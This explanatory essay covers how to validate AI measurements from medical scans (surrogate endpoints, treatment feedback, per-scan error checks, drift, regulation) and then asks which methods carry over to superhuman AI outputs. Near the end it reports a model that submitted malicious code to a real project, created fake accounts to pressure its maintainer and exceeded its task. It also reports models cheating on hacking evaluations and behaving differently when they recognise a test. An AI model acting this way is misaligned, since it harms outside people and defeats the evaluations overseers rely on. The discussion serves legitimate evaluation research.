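Outcome studies of the kind done in opportunistic screening establish that a measurement predicts what happens to patients, but not that acting on it helps them. For example, women with denser bones have fewer fractures, but a drug that makes bones denser does not necessarily prevent fractures. In a trial that Riggs and colleagues published in 1990, fluoride raised the density of the spine by about a third over four years. It did not significantly reduce spinal fractures, and other fractures became more common. At the same density, a woman taking fluoride had weaker bones than one who was not.

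Coronary calcium would also be a poor surrogate in a trial of statins, since these drugs can raise the score while lowering the risk.

The fourth criterion is hard to prove even in a good trial. Patients who reach the same density with and without a drug may have started from different densities, so randomisation no longer ensures that the groups being compared are alike. Bone researchers therefore compared whole trials. Drugs that raised hip density more over 24 months, relative to the comparison group, also prevented more fractures, whatever their mechanism. The researchers used this relationship to calculate how large a difference in density would predict a significant reduction in fractures.

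On 19 December 2025, FDA (2025) accepted the percentage change in total hip density over 24 months as a surrogate for fractures. The decision covers large, late-stage drug trials in post-menopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. Trials that wait for fractures can take two to five years. According to Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis*, FDA's decision came 12 years after the project began.

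*FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (ASBMR, 2025), from the bone research society that led the project, describes the decision more broadly, as covering "image-based biomarkers of bone mineral density". FDA's announcement specifies DXA of the hip and does not mention density from CT. The difference matters because contrast dye in the venous phase raised the Frankfurt patients' median vertebral density by about 12% within minutes, more than most osteoporosis drugs add to the hip in two years. The decision also concerns a drug's average effect in a trial. It does not establish that a rise in one patient's density means her fracture risk has fallen.

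### When treatment makes a correct model look wrong

Once doctors act on a prediction, they can no longer tell from later patients' outcomes whether it was correct. In the earlier example, 1,000 people with a lot of calcium had a 20% risk of a heart attack if untreated, and 1,000 people with little had a 10% risk. Suppose a model predicts both risks correctly, doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is 15% or more, and this time treatment halves the risk. Both groups then have 100 heart attacks. The model appears to overstate the first group's risk by a factor of two, and its area under the curve falls from 0.60 to 0.50, no better than chance.

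A hospital that "corrects" the model by refitting it to these results makes matters worse:

| Round | Predicted risk with a lot of calcium | Do doctors treat? | Heart attacks per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, original model | 20% | Yes | 100 |
| 2, after refitting | 10% | No | 200 |
| 3, after refitting again | 20% | Yes | 100 |

The refitted model in round 2 accurately describes what happened to treated patients. Doctors then read its 10% estimate as the risk without treatment, so 100 more people have heart attacks.

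Feedback can also make a harmful model look accurate. If surgeons refuse to operate on patients whose scans show little muscle, some of those patients will die of the disease that surgery would have treated. Their deaths will seem to confirm that low muscle means a poor prognosis, even if those patients would have survived the operation.

The cleanest remedy is to withhold the result from a random sample of patients. If the hospital didn't notify 200 of the 1,000 high-risk patients and they went untreated, about 40 would have a heart attack, which would again match the model's prediction of 20%. But notification and treatment could have prevented 20 of those heart attacks. The estimate would also be imprecise, because with only 200 patients the 95% confidence interval would be about 14% to 26%. Withholding results is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether notifying patients helps them.

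Telling patients late is easier to justify than never telling them. UCLA's *Health Enhanced Artery Risk Tracking With Widespread Implementation and Screening Effort* describes a planned study of 120,000 people, in which AI will look for calcium on existing chest scans. The researchers will notify some patients and their doctors immediately and the rest six months later. Syfrah (2026) lists outcomes including prescriptions, cholesterol and health care use, but not heart attacks or deaths. Even if the researchers counted heart attacks, six months would be too short to see most of the benefit of treatment. The delayed group could still help check short-term predictions, although its doctors may learn of the calcium from the ordinary radiology report.

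Hospitals can instead allow for treatment in the calculation. If a share s of patients take a drug that cuts their risk by a fraction r, and doctors prescribe it regardless of how ill the patients are, then

observed risk = untreated risk × (1 − s × r)

If 63% of patients are treated and the drug cuts their risk by 30%, an untreated risk of 20% becomes an observed risk of 16.2%, and dividing by 0.811 recovers the 20%. If the drug cuts risk by only 20%, the true untreated risk is 18.5%, so the correction gives too high a figure. The correction is also wrong if doctors prescribe mainly to the sickest patients or if patients stop taking their pills. Randomised withholding does not depend on these assumptions.

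### Extra findings, extra tests and overtreatment

The case for opportunistic screening is that the scan already exists and the finding may be treatable. The American Heart Association's *Opportunistic Detection of Coronary Artery Calcium on Non-Cardiac Chest Computed Tomography* (2025) points out that adding calcium measured on dedicated scans to the traditional risk factors improves risk estimates and can help doctors decide whom to treat. Radiologists could report calcium on ordinary chest scans too, but Blankstein says they often ignore it or mention it where it is easy to miss.

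Calcium on the aortic valve can be a more urgent finding than calcium in the coronary arteries. Hodson (2026) describes in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Detect Heart Disease Faster* how a hospital in Connecticut ran software on the chest scans of about 300 patients to look for it. Eleven had severe calcification and a narrowed valve that ultrasound confirmed. Doctors can replace a narrowed valve, so these patients could benefit a great deal, but the hospital had no comparison group, so we don't know how many would have been diagnosed anyway. *Opportunistic Cardiovascular Assessment During Lung Cancer Screening with Low-Dose Computed Tomography* examines whether doctors have a defined action to take for each heart finding and what evidence supports that action.

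The main burden on patients is the follow-up after a finding. Radiologists in the National Lung Screening Trial, working without AI, reported significant incidental findings in 34% of 26,455 participants. In NOTIFY-1, 15.1% of notified patients had further tests for coronary disease, compared with 2.3% of those not notified. AI INFORM found no such increase in non-invasive heart imaging (16.6% against 16.9%), and the trial was large enough to make an increase of more than about 5 percentage points unlikely. One possible reason for the difference is that NOTIFY-1 also sent patients a picture of their own calcium, which may have led them to ask for tests. The ROBINSCA trial, which used dedicated scans, is somewhat reassuring about anxiety. *Coronary artery calcium score* reports that calcium screening in that trial made no difference to quality of life or clinically relevant anxiety compared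 with traditional risk scoring.

Overdiagnosis means finding a real abnormality that would never have harmed the patient. Nobody can tell in advance which patients with calcium are overdiagnosed, but the earlier estimate gives an idea of how many people doctors would treat without benefit. In AI INFORM, notification led about 44 more people in every 100 to start or increase treatment. If the ten-year risk among those notified is 10% and the 8% reduction lasts, notification prevents 0.8 events per 100 people notified, or one for every 55 extra people treated. That may be worthwhile for a cheap drug with mostly mild side effects, but it would not be if many of the 55 also had an invasive test.

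### What regulators accept as evidence

Regulators do not always require a trial showing that patients live longer. FDA has cleared the calcium program used in AI INFORM and the two programs that the Connecticut hospital uses. FDA clearance normally rests on performance tests and a comparison with a product already on the market, so it is mainly evidence for the first of the three claims. CaRi-Heart also has FDA authorisation. *Caristo Diagnostics’ CaRi-Heart Coronary Inflammation Technology Authorized by U.S. FDA* (HMP Global Learning Network), which announced the authorisation, cites studies of prediction in large populations.

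In 2023, NICE asked for more evidence, including data on costs and on how the score changes doctors' decisions. Ideally, NICE wanted a study that followed patients long enough to detect a reduction in cardiac events or deaths. Because such a study might be difficult, it agreed to accept linked evidence, in which separate studies support each step from score to treatment to outcome. In November 2025, NICE decided to update its guidance (*Review decision*, 2025).

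On 2 December 2026, NICE recommended CaRi-Heart for people who have a cardiac CT scan after chest pain. NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI technology that predicts heart attack risk approved for NHS use* reports that about half of the more than 1,600 participants in an NHS pilot started a statin or took a higher dose after CaRi-Heart reclassified their risk. It also reports a modelling estimate, by the University of Oxford team behind the technology, that CaRi-Heart could prevent 12% of cardiac deaths and 11% of heart attacks in people who have these scans.

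The pilot figure probably overstates the program's effect, because some patients with chest pain would have had their statins changed anyway. In AI INFORM, 19% of the usual-care group started or increased treatment without a notification. The modelled figures depend on how much of the change in treatment the program caused and on whether statins work as well in patients chosen by this score as they did in the original trials.

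The NHS could still test the estimate by randomising the order in which hospitals receive the program. About 300,000 people in England have these scans each year. If 1% of them would otherwise have a heart attack during follow-up and the 11% reduction is right, there would be about 1,500 heart attacks among 150,000 patients scanned without the program and 1,335 among 150,000 scanned with it. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, although differences between hospitals would make the result less certain. Once every hospital has the program, there will be no comparison group.

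## Detecting a wrong result in an individual scan

A program can pass every test described so far and still give one patient a badly wrong number. Suppose it measures muscle area almost perfectly on 99 scans out of 100 and reads 40% too low on the other one. Its average error is only 0.4%, which few studies would detect, but a surgeon might refuse to operate on that one patient because of the wrong measurement.

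Corso, Martinel and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of Synthetic Megavoltage Computed Tomography (MVCT) for Dose Calculation in Radiotherapy*, tested a network for patients whose metal dental work leaves streaks across their CT scans. The network converts these scans into images like those from a megavoltage scanner, whose higher-energy X-rays are much less affected by metal. The researchers calculated each patient's radiation dose on both the synthetic and real megavoltage images, then measured the share of points at which the doses agreed within a tolerance of 2% in dose and 2 mm in position. The average for 19 patients was 94.3%, above the accepted minimum of 90%, but one patient's result was 88.7%.

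Corso and colleagues expect a physicist to review such a case in practice. However, they could calculate the 88.7% only because they had a real megavoltage scan, which the network is meant to make unnecessary. A hospital without a megavoltage scanner would need another way to find such a patient.

### Impossible numbers and plausible ones

In *Technical Adequacy of Fully Automated Artificial Intelligence Body Composition Tools*, Pooler, Garrett and colleagues (2023) ran three programs, one each for bone, muscle and fat, on 11,699 abdominal CT examinations from 777 outside institutions. They counted a result as a failure if it fell outside a reference range. At least one program failed in 268 examinations (2.3%). The bone program failed in 2.2% of examinations, the muscle program in 0.9% and the fat program in 1.1%.

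Medical Xpress' *Technical adequacy of artificial intelligence body composition assessed in external CT* (2023) shows two failures of the bone program. In a patient with metal hardware in her spine, the program detected that its segmentation had failed and returned a default value of −10,000 HU, which is clearly not a bone density. In a second patient, it returned −146 HU because the slice included a pocket of gas in her spine. The program did not detect this problem, but the value is lower than that of fat, so it cannot be right for bone.

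A smaller pocket of gas would have been harder to notice. If the woman's bone measured 120 HU and the gas −1000 HU, a reading of −146 HU means that gas made up about 24% of the measured region. With 5% gas, the reading would have been 64 HU. That is believable for a 78-year-old with osteoporosis, and her doctor might have treated her for the disease.

Pooler and colleagues could not count errors of this kind, because they classed every value inside the range as adequate. Their 97.7% is therefore the share of examinations in which all three results were plausible, whether or not they were accurate. Some results they labeled failures may have been accurate readings from unusual patients, since they found no cause for 59.4% of the bone program's failures.

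The most common cause they identified was a wrong voxel size recorded in the scan file. All three programs failed on all 81 examinations it affected. Measured area is proportional to the square of the pixel width, so if the pixels are 0.7 mm wide and the file gives 1 mm, a muscle area of 107 cm² is reported as 218 cm². If the file gives 0.8 mm, the result is 140 cm², which looks normal. All but one of the 81 examinations came from the same scanner model, so a hospital that uses this model could have a failure rate far above 2.3%.

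### What FDA asks manufacturers to test

FDA's 2022 guidance on quantitative imaging recommends ten steps for assessing a program's technical performance:

1. Define what the software measures and the conditions of use.
2. Choose a reference standard and performance measures, such as bias and precision.
3. Characterise performance under the conditions on the label.
4. Decide what to count as one case, such as a patient or a lesion.
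5. Choose the statistics, such as limits of agreement.
6. Set a pass mark that suits the intended use.
7. Plan the sample and the analysis.
8. Collect the data.
9. Analyse them.
10. Compare the results with the pass mark.

Setting the pass mark before collecting data prevents a manufacturer from choosing one that the results meet. The conditions of use limit what the tests cover. If the label requires pixels narrower than 1 mm, FDA does not expect tests on wider ones, so a result from a scan with 1.2 mm pixels has not been validated.

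The guidance then describes three versions of a tool that measures blood vessel narrowing. With the manual version, the user makes the measurement and can see where the number came from. The manufacturer mainly has to show that the software calculates the geometry correctly, for example on a digital phantom with simple shapes.

A semi-automated tool includes steps that even an expert cannot follow, but the user inspects each result and can correct it. The FDA considers this review a reasonable protection against gross errors. Because users may miss small errors, it recommends more thorough testing than for a manual tool, and it wants manufacturers to test both the automated steps and the edited results.

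A fully automated tool gives users no opportunity to correct the result, so FDA recommends stronger validation and more information about uncertainty. The manufacturer should test the tool on patient scans that represent the expected range of uses, including cases likely to challenge the algorithm. FDA also says manufacturers should generally help users understand when the tool will produce an error that "may not be easily identifiable".

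A manufacturer can warn only about failures it knows of, and Pooler and colleagues could not explain most of the bone program's failures even after reviewing them. The ten steps also assess the program as a whole rather than individual scans. A program that fails badly on 1% of scans could still meet a pass mark based on averages or on 95% limits of agreement.

FDA has since drafted broader recommendations in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which match the evidence to the type of output. Software that estimates a defined measurement may need a precision study, software that measures something less well defined may need evidence of construct validity, and software that predicts outcomes may need long-term patient data. FDA also recommends that test data generally come from different hospitals than the training data.

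The draft's main addition is that manufacturers should have a plan to detect and respond to changes in performance after sale, though FDA generally does not require them to submit the plan when they apply for clearance. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that finalising the draft was among FDA's top priorities for the next 12 months.

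FDA (2026) has also asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. According to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, the proposed framework takes into account how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Similarly, the 2022 guidance called for stronger validation of tools whose output users cannot correct.

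### Checking one result

A radiologist can see within seconds that the software has included part of the liver in its outline of the kidney, even though they cannot read a volume in millilitres off the scan. In *Sarcopenia Predicts Outcome After Chemoimmunotherapy, Not Chemotherapy, in Advanced Lung Cancer*, researchers inspected the automatic outlines and corrected errors. At 30 seconds per slice, inspecting one slice from each of 10,000 scans would take about 83 hours, compared with at least 2,500 hours to trace the same slices by hand.

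Inspecting the outline will not reveal an error that leaves it unchanged. If the file gives the wrong pixel size, the outline can fit the muscle perfectly while the area is wrong. Contrast dye can change a vertebra's measured density without moving its edges.

Software can also check the scan before measuring it. *Longitudinal evaluation of intra-patient changes in computed tomography-based body composition measures* describes programs that convert every scan to slices 3 mm thick, correct attenuation offsets, and check that the scan covers enough of the body. These steps prevent some errors but depend on the file being correct. For example, converting the slice thickness requires the original thickness.

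Checking results against a plausible range catches only extreme values. Narrowing the range catches more errors but also flags more patients who really are very thin or very ill, and these may be the patients a doctor most needs to know about. Comparing a result with the same patient's earlier scan is a stronger check. A muscle area of 100 cm² is unremarkable in general, but if the patient had 150 cm² six months ago, either the patient is seriously ill or one of the measurements is wrong, so someone should look at the scan.

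Another option is to run a second algorithm and flag large disagreements. The two programs that Klug and colleagues compared had limits of agreement of about ±18 cm² for muscle area, so a hospital using both would flag more than 5% of scans if it set its threshold below that. Two algorithms may also share errors. If the three programs in Pooler and colleagues' study had failed independently, all three would have been expected to fail together in about 0.02 examinations. They failed together in 92, mostly because of the wrong voxel size, which would also affect a second algorithm that reads the same file.

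Software can also estimate the uncertainty of each result. One method is to train several networks from different random starting points and see how much their measurements of a scan differ. If five networks give kidney volumes of 131 to 136 ml, the result is probably more reliable than if they give 95 to 160 ml. But the networks learned from the same outlines, so they can all make the same error.

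The FDA prefers software to show uncertainty on the screen, and cautions that tests under controlled conditions will probably understate the uncertainty in clinical use. Uncertainty ranges that are accurate overall can still be unreliable for some groups of patients. Suppose a program's 95% ranges contain the true value for 98% of patients without metal in the spine but only 40% of those with it. If 5% of patients have such metal, the ranges still contain the true value for about 95% of patients overall.

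Some software tries to detect scans unlike those it was trained on by comparing either the scan settings or the patterns that the network computes from the image. This would be useful for programs like the one in *Implementation of Fully Automated AI-Integrated System for Body Composition Assessment on Computed Tomography*, which was tested at hospitals with standardised scan protocols. The paper warns that other scanners or protocols might affect the program's performance. But software can still measure an unfamiliar scan correctly, so a flagged scan doesn't necessarily have a wrong result. The check can also miss errors in scans that resemble the training data, which may include a scan with a small pocket of gas in one vertebra.

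### False alarms and missed errors

When errors are rare, most of the results that an automatic check flags are correct, even if the check is fairly good. Suppose a hospital measures 10,000 scans and 1% of the results have gross errors. The check catches 80% of the errors but flags 5% of the correct results. It flags 80 of the 100 errors and 495 of the 9,900 correct results. Only 14% of the 575 flagged results are wrong, and the check misses 20 errors.

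The result depends heavily on how common errors are:

| Share of results with gross errors | Errors caught | False alarms | Errors missed | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 2 | 2% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 20 | 14% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 200 | 64% |

The check is still worthwhile at an error rate of 1%. It leaves an error rate of 0.2% among unflagged results, and reviewing all 575 flags would take about 19 hours at two minutes each. But reviewers who see six false alarms for every real error may start to dismiss flags without looking properly.

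A second check with the same accuracy helps only if it makes different mistakes. If the two checks err independently and the hospital reviews every scan that either one flags, it catches 96 of the 100 errors but has 965 false alarms. If it reviews only scans that both flag, it has 25 false alarms but catches only 64 errors. If both checks miss the same errors, reviewing every scan that either one flags still leaves 20 errors undetected.

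These calculations assume that the hospital knows how many errors the check catches. Pooler and colleagues' study shows how often a range check flags a result, but to find out how many errors it misses, people would also have to inspect a large sample of unflagged scans. If 0.2% of unflagged results are wrong, a hospital that inspects 300 of them has a better than even chance of finding no errors.

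### Drift and periodic testing

Results can also drift, meaning they change after a hospital adopts the AI software even though its patients have not changed. Suppose new reconstruction software raises every vertebral density by 8 HU. If densities average 150 HU with a standard deviation of 42 HU, the share of patients below a threshold of 100 HU falls from about 12% to 8%. The threshold then misses about a third of the osteoporosis cases, even though every scan and every number looks normal.

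The FDA's draft warns that users may not notice such changes, particularly if the process is highly automated. Predictions pose an additional problem because the doctor who sees the prediction may not be the one who later sees the patient's outcome.

The measuring software can change too. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can get advance approval for planned changes to an AI device. It then does not need a new application for each change the plan covers (Ballard Spahr, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). This makes known errors easier to fix, but two scans of the same patient may go through different software versions. RAPS (2024) reports that FDA added a section on version control when it first finalised this guidance.

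Drift that nobody could see in one scan can show up in the average of many scans. If the hospital measures 500 patients a month, the monthly average has a standard error of about 1.9 HU, so a shift of 8 HU would stand out. But the average would also rise if the hospital started scanning younger patients. To find the cause, the hospital can rerun the software on a fixed set of stored scans, where any change in the results must come from the software or the computer it runs on. Regular scans of a phantom can reveal a change in the scanner.

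*A joint ESTRO and AAPM guideline for development, clinical validation and reporting* (Hurkmans, Bibault and colleagues, 2024) gives 19 statements on AI in radiotherapy on behalf of the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO) and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM). According to Corso and colleagues, the guideline strongly recommends quality checks before a hospital introduces an AI tool and before the tool returns to clinical use after each update or upgrade. They add that standardised protocols for these checks are not yet well established.

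Testing only after updates to the AI tool would miss the 8 HU shift, because only the scanner's reconstruction software changed. Hospitals therefore also need to test after any change to the scanner, and at regular intervals in case nobody reports a change. If new measuring software caused the drift, the hospital can remeasure the stored scans with the old version. If the scanner caused it, the hospital would have to estimate a correction or reconstruct the images from the raw X-ray data, which it may not have kept.

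## What carries over to other AI outputs beyond human ability

People often can't produce a right answer to compare with the output of chess programs, AI forecasters or AI that does mathematics, and the same is true of software that measures kidneys. Most of the methods for validating scan measurements have counterparts for these other systems, but the counterparts depend on conditions that imaging software usually meets and other kinds of AI often don't.

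### Consistency checks in place of repeat scans

Scanning a patient twice reveals errors even when the true value is unknown. A similar test for other AI is to ask related questions whose correct answers must be consistent with each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies this test to chess, forecasting and legal decisions. If an AI gives a football team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one figure is wrong.

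Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person, rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Fluri and colleagues rotated or mirrored 200,000 artificial positions without pawns, which does not change who should win. The rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of them. When they swapped the two players' pieces in 400,000 positions from a database of games, the rating changed that much in only about 0.01%. In one master-level game, Leela recommended a move for Black, then lowered its estimate of Black's chances from 68% to 0% once the move was played. These results prove that some of Leela's ratings are wrong, but they do not show that it plays badly, since it can still beat any person.

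The same researchers tested two language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both now long superseded. They asked for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, the probability that it would not. The sum of the two answers differed from 100% by more than 20 points in 52.6% of cases for GPT-3.5-turbo and 10.9% for GPT-4. The models failed a check based on Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A, in 68.6% and 58.8% of cases respectively. Fluri and colleagues suggest that complicated checks like this one could keep exposing errors as models improve. But part of the high failure rate may come from the scoring, because they took the square root of the discrepancy in the Bayes check before applying the cut-off of 0.2, so a discrepancy of only 0.04 counted as a failure.

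In the legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects and to invented versions of them with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases it refused bail to the suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. Lawyers would agree that those pairs of decisions make no sense, even though they may disagree about who should get bail.

Like repeat scans, consistency checks give a minimum for the error but no maximum. Suppose an AI gives a 70% chance that an event will happen and a 50% chance that it won't. The second answer implies a 50% chance that it will, so the AI has in effect made two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.5. If the outcome is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

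mean squared error = (average forecast − outcome)² + (half the gap between forecasts)²

The average forecast is 0.6 and half the gap is 0.1, so the inconsistency adds 0.01 to the error whatever the outcome. The other term can be much larger, and the check doesn't measure it. An AI that answered 50% to every question would pass the checks on opposites, rewordings and Bayes' rule, just as software that reported 134 ml for every kidney would be perfectly repeatable.

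Consistency can still be a useful early sign of accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and colleagues measured inconsistency by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against an AI's forecasts. More consistent AI forecasters also tended to prove more accurate once the outcomes were known. This correlation might not survive if developers trained their models to pass the checks. Fluri and colleagues tried a mild version of this by instructing GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Failures on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded questions and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. Each increase amounts to only five questions and so may be due to chance, but there was no sign that the improvement had spread to these other checks.

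### Planted answers and weak labels

The equivalent of a phantom is a task in which the examiner has planted the answer. For example, a software company could test its code reviewers by planting 100 bugs in a large program. Suppose the reviewers find 80 of the planted bugs and 40 real ones. If real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found about 80% of them, so there were about 50 and 10 remain. If real bugs are only half as easy to find, there were about 100 and 60 remain. The estimate therefore depends on how closely the planted bugs resemble real ones, which is the problem of commutability again.

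Imperfect manual tracings correspond to weak labels, which are training answers from a person or program less capable than the AI being trained. A network can become more accurate than its labels. If every kidney tracing has a random error of 8 ml plus a shared overestimate of 5 ml, a network trained on thousands of them can average out most of the random error, but it will learn the overestimate.

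In 2023 OpenAI studied whether something similar happens with language models, under the name weak-to-strong generalisation. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. The trained model typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor. OpenAI's measure of success was

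performance gap recovered = (trained model − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where the ceiling is the score of the strong model when trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the trained model scores 81%, it has recovered 70% of the gap.

AI has since become better than people at finding ways to close this gap. According to intelligibberish (2026), two Anthropic researchers recovered 23% of it in seven days, while nine AI agents working in parallel recovered 97% in five days. Calculating these percentages requires the correct answers, so the experiments are a kind of phantom test. They show that a training method works where people can check the result, but it is an assumption that it works equally well where they can't. A bias shared by all the labels, like the extra 5 ml, would go unnoticed there.

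### Four conditions for using the imaging methods

Tests on a sample of scans are good evidence about the next patient's scan if four conditions hold:

1. The software does the same kind of task each time, and its errors are stable.
2. The test cases resemble real ones.
3. The software behaves the same way when someone is testing it.
4. Outcomes arrive soon enough to be useful.

Imaging software does not always meet these conditions. A new scanner can change its errors, and deaths take years to count. But a program that measures kidneys measures them in the same way thousands of times, which makes it much easier to validate than an AI that does a different job every day. The conditions matter less if someone can check every output, as the first two rows of this table show:

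| Output | Same task, stable errors | Tests resemble real cases | Same behaviour in tests | Outcomes in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Within a day |
| Protein design | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Yes, for binding |
| Forecast | Partly | For short-range questions | Probably | Often not |
| Large software change | No | Partly | Doubtful | For some failures |
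| Judgement of research | Partly | Partly | Unknown | Rarely |

### A proof that a machine can check

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, so reading it at ten seconds a line would take about 24 years of full-time work.

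Nobody has to read the proof, because it is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists checks made on the day of the release. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors. The main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. With additional axioms, a proof could assume what it was supposed to prove. The files from Mathlib, the public library of mathematics that the proof uses, were identical to the official copies. Independently written proof checkers also accepted the proof, one in less than 28 minutes. A fault in one checker is unlikely to recur in another that different people wrote in a different programming language.

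The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. One of its four criteria, that the formal statement of the hypothesis is correct, required human judgement. This criterion is the equivalent of construct validity for a proof. If an AI wrote both a theorem and its proof, the proof could be flawless even if the theorem meant something other than its name suggests. Here the statement was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's proof proves exactly that statement.

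Lean's check is a better reference than any available for a medical scan because it is exact and covers the whole proof. A pressure wire has some error, and doctors use it on only a few patients. An invalid step in a proof would fail Lean's check even if the AI that wrote it were unreliable or behaved differently when tested.

### Protein designs in the laboratory

A laboratory can test a protein design by making the protein and measuring whether it binds to its target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that proteins based on designs from GPT-6.2 showed evidence of binding across five targets. UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 11%.

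An 11% success rate may be good enough here because the laboratory can discard the failures, though it would be far too low for software that measures kidneys. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, testing 20 gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one that works. The 11% is the success rate of the whole procedure, not of GPT-6.2 alone, because specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates.

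The test has errors of its own. If 110 of 1,000 designs appear to bind, and the test wrongly reports binding for 2% of the designs that don't bind, about 18 of the 110 are false. A laboratory can estimate this error rate by testing proteins with scrambled sequences as a negative control. Binding is also only a surrogate for what a drug developer wants, because a protein can bind tightly to its target and still be toxic or have no effect on the disease. Testing for those problems takes much longer than testing for binding.

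### Forecasts and the wait for outcomes

Once the outcomes are known, researchers can check a forecaster's calibration just as they check predicted risks of illness. This works well for questions that come in large numbers and resolve quickly, such as next week's weather, and badly for rare events. It takes about 1,000 forecasts to distinguish a forecaster whose "1%" events happen 1% of the time from one whose "1%" events happen 2% of the time, and nobody can collect that many comparable forecasts about an unprecedented event.

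Imaging researchers can avoid a long wait by testing on old cases. This is harder with language models because their training data may include the outcomes. For this reason, Fluri and colleagues left out questions that would resolve before 2025. Developers can test a model on events that happened after its training data ends, but that limits the test to short-range questions. A model's accuracy on next month's events is weak evidence that its forecasts for 2035 are accurate, and developers will have replaced the model many times by then.

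A forecast can look wrong because people acted on it, just as a predicted risk can look wrong because the patient was treated. For example, a government might prevent an epidemic because an AI predicted one. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't handle predictions that influence their own outcomes.

### Software changes and hidden faults

A large software change falls between a proof and a forecast. Part of it may have an exact specification. For example, a sorting program must return the same items in the right order, and Lean could in principle check a proof that it always does. But many changes have vaguer aims that nobody can write as a theorem, such as making a website easier to use.

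Programmers therefore mostly rely on tests, which cover a sample of situations. If a program handles 3,000 randomly chosen inputs without an error, its failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. That calculation assumes failures are accidental. If the author has hidden a fault that only one particular input triggers, 3,000 random inputs will almost certainly miss it, and an attacker who knows that input can trigger the fault at any time.

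AI has already tried to insert a hidden fault of this kind. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and Mythos 5 went beyond this task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

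AI models can also manipulate the tests. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that UK AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of AI hacking abilities. If a model can pass a test without doing the job, its score no longer measures how well it does the job. A segmentation network can exploit a shortcut too, but it can't edit the test or create accounts to influence the examiner.

### Judging research when experts disagree

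Judging a research proposal is much further from measurement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals, with four scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

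To get clearer answers, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs for which a researcher still felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers match the labels on these 77% of the time. A more common measure of agreement gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs. The filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the close decisions, where a funder would probably most want help.

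The best AI model, Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. Allowing for errors in the labels raises its estimated accuracy to about 64%, if the labels and the other researchers are equally accurate and err independently. Under those assumptions, each is right about which proposal is better 87% of the time, and they would agree about 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). Even a perfect judge would match only 87% of the labels. If the ten researchers share the same mistaken tastes, however, the 87% and 64% estimates are off by an unknown amount.

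It isn't certain that Fable 5 has any skill at this task. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best of 19 judges who each applied a consistent rule unrelated to quality would typically score about 60% on 92 independent pairs. Fable 5's score did rise from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, which is some evidence of skill. A clearer weakness appeared in a consistency check, where reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' probability estimates by up to 25 percentage points.

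Outcomes could be a better reference than opinions, at least for some research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose ways of training models to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Public benchmarks already measured these failures, so the scores could show which proposals worked, but many research questions have no such benchmark.

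### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a scan program, a language model can detect signs that it is being tested, mention them in its written reasoning and act differently as a result. A scan program may measure a phantom differently from a patient, but it doesn't change its behavior in response to being tested.

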